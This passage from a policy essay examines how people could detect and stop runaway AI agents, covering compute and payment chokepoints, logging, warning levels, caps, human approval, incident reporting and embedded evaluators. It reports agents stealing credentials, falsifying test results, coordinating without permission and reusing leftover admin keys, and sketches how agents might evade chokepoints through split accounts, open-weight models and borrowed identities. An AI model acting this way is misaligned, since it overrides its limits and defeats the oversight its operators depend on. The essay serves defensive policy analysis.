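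Critics dispute how likely gradual disempowerment is. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The essay suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. It also argues that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims could be a very good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

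Commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues, one person replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race or invent cleverer threats. The commenter is unsure which, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at once.

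The suggestion that people could respond as problems emerge is the most relevant to stopping an agent, but it is only partly convincing. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind after the Hugging Face incident, so even a company under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes accept a costly halt. But the example of the firm shows that waiting can make it harder to respond. Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worries more about concentrated power than about complete disempowerment, but agrees that some protections would be hard to regain once lost.

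People may still be able to stop an AI system even when they are reluctant to accept the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that depending on AI or temporarily handing decisions to it permanently disempowers people only if they also have no realistic way of regaining their influence. A society that could switch off its AI systems, but only by causing a severe recession, would still have a way to do so, at least for as long as some people knew how to run things without AI.

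### Chokepoints in chips, clouds and payments

The main argument that people can stop a runaway agent is that it would have to rely on only a few companies. The most capable closed models run only on machines that their developers control or approve. If an agent uses such a model, the developer can cut it off everywhere at once by blocking its account, without having to find the computers it works on.

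An agent needs specialised chips to run its own copy of a large model, and most of these are in data centres. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is unusually suitable for regulation because authorities can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But these companies control only the supply of new chips, so they could slow an agent's growth over months but could not immediately stop it from using chips that are already installed.

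Cloud companies can act much faster. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and each can close an account within minutes. A large group of agents would also be easy to notice if it ran in one place, because of the electricity it would use. With the income in METR's fraud example, rogue agents could rent about 11,400 A100 chips, which use about 4.6 megawatts at full load before cooling, roughly as much as 3,800 American homes use on average. But if the agents rented those chips from many providers, they would be a small part of each provider's business.

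Cryptocurrency payments often depend on companies that authorities can influence. Allen and colleagues report that new systems for payments between agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. A few companies issue most stablecoins, and the two best known, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when authorities request it under sanctions. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money must follow financial regulations. An agent could avoid both the issuers and the exchanges by holding other tokens and spending them directly on computing power, but its savings could lose half their value in a bad month, and fewer sellers would accept them.

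Defenders can also use AI, as Anthropic did to search its transcripts, and they often have better models, more computing power and lawful access to the records. AI helps them most with finding copies of an agent and least with the other conditions for stopping it, because a faster search does not produce a court order, bring back leaked data or make a firm willing to lose revenue.

Open-weight models make an agent harder to stop in several ways. Developers cannot cut off a model that people have already downloaded, and deleting it from the original website does not remove the other copies. Scarce hardware is also less of an obstacle for smaller models, some of which can run on one data-centre chip or, very slowly, on a set of cheap TV boxes. Smaller models are also best suited to networks of privately owned chips. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, such as running a model, to cost less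 on these networks than in a conventional cloud, while slow connections between the machines hold back very large jobs.

The chokepoints are therefore most effective against agents that run on the largest models, which could also do the most damage, and least effective against agents that run on small open-weight models. For now, the agents on small models are less capable, and a defender with a better model has a good chance of containing them. That advantage will last only if defenders keep improving as fast as the models that anyone can download, and if the owners of thousands of ordinary machines act on what the defenders find.

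## What would give people more sight of agents and more time to act?

Measures against runaway agents can help people notice an unwanted act sooner, slow the agent's gains, or speed up the response. Suppose, as before, that an agent starts with 10 machines and doubles the number every 12 hours, and that its owner takes three days to notice and two more to stop it.

| Change | Machines when the agent stops |
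|---|---|
| None | 10,240 |
| The owner notices after one day | 640 |
| The agent's holdings double every 24 hours | 320 |
| The owner needs 12 hours to stop it | 1,280 |
| All three changes | 28 |

When growth compounds, several modest measures together can do more than a single very good one. Hardly anyone has tried these measures on a real runaway agent, so most of the evidence comes from incidents where they were missing.

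### Identifiers and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, compares ways of finding out who uses AI agents, where, how and why: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's requests, so that a website's operator can tell that they come from an agent and whom to contact about it. A log records what the agent did, so that people can reconstruct it later.

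After Hugging Face disclosed the attack of July 2026, OpenAI took four days to connect it to its own agents. An identifier could have revealed the owner at once, but an agent that uses stolen credentials may not send one. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents that follow the rules. If nearly all of those agents sent identifiers, websites could be more suspicious of automated traffic that lacked them.

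Uptake has been slow. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites since 2025, which lets a site confirm where they came from, but Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as a gap in August 2026. They explain that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A firm can label and log every agent it runs. When several firms' agents operate in one marketplace, the firms need common rules, and on the open internet no central authority can impose any.

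Storing logs is cheap. If a firm's agents take a million actions a day and each record takes up five kilobytes, six months of logs fill about 900 gigabytes, which cost around $18 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the logs of an agent that handles email or medical bookings contain other people's messages and health information. Chan and his co-authors also discuss the power that such records could give to whoever holds them.

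Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to cover OpenAI's delay in recording the Medicare breach. But the EU has postponed these obligations, and they may not apply to most agents.

### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies distinguish between indicators, signs that would point to a coming threat, and indications, observed instances of those signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI and proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

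The observed cases determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 3 requires several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern. Signs of Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The report takes no position on the current level.

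The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale. The agents took credentials, falsified results and coordinated with each other without permission, which matches three indicators and points to Level 4. But they were taking a test, and Level 1 is for signs that appear only in tests. The framework, which came out five months before the attack, needs a rule for tests in which agents reach real systems.

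A warning level is easy to publish, but it helps only if people have agreed what to do when it rises. Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered no action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that systems may already be in use at scale by the time the level reaches 4, and that AI may then act too fast for people to contain it.

### What outsiders can detect

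People outside AI companies can look for warning signs in public data. Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 observable traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. Only two score high on both: conversations published by users in which an AI system disobeys or manipulates them, and output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already collected hundreds of incidents from published conversations.

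For agents that accumulate resources, the most relevant trace is unexpected copying or new outside connections across cloud systems. Bollinger and colleagues rate this trace high in value but low in feasibility, unless a regulator can demand access to providers' records. They conclude that public data alone isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

This kind of monitoring intrudes little on privacy, since users chose to publish the conversations, and it does not depend on the goodwill of AI companies. It needs funding from outside the industry, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the single most important step. It would probably have missed the Medicare breach, because no member of the public was talking to that agent.

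### Caps and expiring permissions

A spending or compute cap limits an agent's growth even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. Either the account owner or the cloud provider can set one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop with 20 experts, recommends that AI companies use tools such as compute limits on experiments to detect serious misuse of compute by their own agents.

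An owner who caps each agent's spending also needs to cap the total. If 700 agents may each spend $50 a day, together they can spend $35,000 a day, and one agent may be directing the others.

Owners can also limit an agent's permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend the established security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. Listing what an agent may do can block actions that a list of prohibitions misses. In the Philadelphia case, Claude's instructions listed forbidden acts but didn't include submitting forms among them. A list of permitted actions would have excluded the false tip even if nobody had anticipated it.

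Expiry dates stop old permissions from piling up. An agent that collects five credentials a day holds 300 after 60 days if they never expire, but no more than 35 if each lasts a week. Inside OpenAI, later agents regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left behind. If those keys had been short-lived, the later agents would have had fewer working keys to find.

All these limits make agents less useful. An agent that reaches its cap at midnight does nothing until morning, and owners who find this annoying will raise the cap. Stix and colleagues expect that there will be growing economic pressure to give AI systems broader access. Training may also have taught an agent to get around obstacles like an expired permission, so the agent needs an easy, permitted way to ask for a renewal.

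### Human approval before irreversible acts

Requiring a person's approval for every action would make agents nearly useless. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each approval takes three minutes, an hour of its work needs 50 hours of review. Reviewing only the actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money, would take six minutes if there were two of them in that hour. Anyone who read a request to delete the live system before the AWS outage of December 2025 would probably have refused it.

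The main objection is that approval becomes a formality, because reviewers pay less attention over time and start to trust an agent that has usually been right. Clymer and colleagues concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear.

The objection is very strong against frequent approvals but weaker against rare ones. A firm could also measure how often its reviewers miss bad requests by slipping some in among the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice. If a reviewer refuses 12 out of 20, the firm knows that approval stops roughly 60% of bad acts and that it should not rely on approval alone.

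Making the act reversible is often a better solution. If deleted data stays recoverable for 30 days, a mistaken approval does much less damage. This does not work for data that an agent sends outside the firm, so firms should save their reviewers' attention for those transfers.

### Identity checks by sellers of compute

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies selling large amounts of compute check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. A provider that knows who its customer is can contact them when an account shows unusual activity. Identity checks were also among the hardest obstacles for models in the RepliBench tests of self-replication.

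Proposals of this kind mostly aim at people who train large models, but a runaway agent may need far less computing power. In METR's fraud example, rogue agents could rent 11,400 chips. If they split these across 1,000 accounts, each account would rent about 11 chips and spend around $550 a day, as many small firms do. A rule strict enough to cover those accounts would also require students and start-ups to hand over identity documents.

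Identity checks on compute buyers would mainly slow agents that pay for their own compute, which so far seem less likely to succeed than agents that steal it. Agents running on stolen machines would avoid the checks entirely, and paying agents could get around them by using a willing person's identity or buying from networks that don't ask for one.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

A shutdown plan specifies in advance who may stop an agent, which signs justify stopping it, and how its work will continue afterwards. Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are broad and easy to carry out, and Clymer and colleagues recommend plans that restrict agents' access as soon as suspicious activity appears. Companies can adopt such plans without waiting for a law.

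Knight Capital's staff had no rule for disconnecting a faulty system, and OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. A rehearsal might have shown OpenAI beforehand that it could easily overlook a version.

Switching an agent off for two hours every quarter, as a rehearsal, takes up less than 0.1% of its working time. Employees have to do the agent's work during those hours, which helps ensure that the firm can still manage without it in a real shutdown. But a rehearsal tests only the shutdown of copies that the firm knows about.

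### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach.

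The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules come closer to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased research model.

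Britain relies largely on voluntary commitments. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked which reporting requirements cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

Even a broad reporting duty would remove only part of the delay, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have moved OpenAI's notice from 83 days after the breach to 69. The duty would also give companies an incentive to search less for incidents, so that they have less to report. Reporting duties therefore work best alongside rules about logs and monitoring.

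### Independent investigations

METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, the investigators should find out what motivated an agent, how training produced that motive and whether the company's remedy addresses the cause. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

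The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this, because the researchers had only six days and could not run the main model. Even so, Redwood Research calls OpenAI's release of about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning an excellent precedent.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones establish the basic facts sooner. Either kind would let people correct the training that caused an incident and recognise the next one earlier, though neither would help to stop the incident under investigation. Investigators currently depend on a company's invitation, whereas in aviation the US National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to demand evidence.

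### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR (2026) likewise considers it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than a single model at release.

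In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

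OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay under the terms of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team may publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

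Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

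Von Arx's objection matters because staff often know things that no test reveals. An evaluator who could talk freely to the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May might have heard about it, but one limited to assigned data and approved contacts probably would not have.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic refused in a letter on 4 December. It accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify but argued that the missing information could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that confidential disclosure would avoid this problem, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne). His proposal seems reasonable, since a committee can check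 evidence without publishing it, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Embedded evaluation is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. It adds that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Evaluators may hesitate to publish bad news if their budget depends on the company they assess, or if they earn money by helping businesses adopt AI, as Accenture does.

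### Does competition punish the cautious?

A company that limits its agents' permissions and waits for approvals gets less work out of them than a rival that does neither. Customers will notice the slower work, perhaps without noticing that it is safer. Byrne's letter raises the related concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

The objection applies mainly to measures that slow agents down. Logs and rehearsals add very little burden, and an incident can set a company back more than the precautions would have, as OpenAI's paused training run suggests. Some companies also accept delays. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), an MP refers in a question to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model, though the government's answer doesn't confirm or discuss it.

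Companies can abandon voluntary caution at any time, however. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The most direct answer to the competition objection is a rule that binds all competitors. If every company has to spend 2% of its agents' time on approvals, none falls behind the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, according to the company's letter to Byrne, though such a limit might also suit a company that is already ahead.

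National laws do not bind foreign rivals. The British government says it will put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, where it will have to persuade governments whose companies are competing to develop AI.
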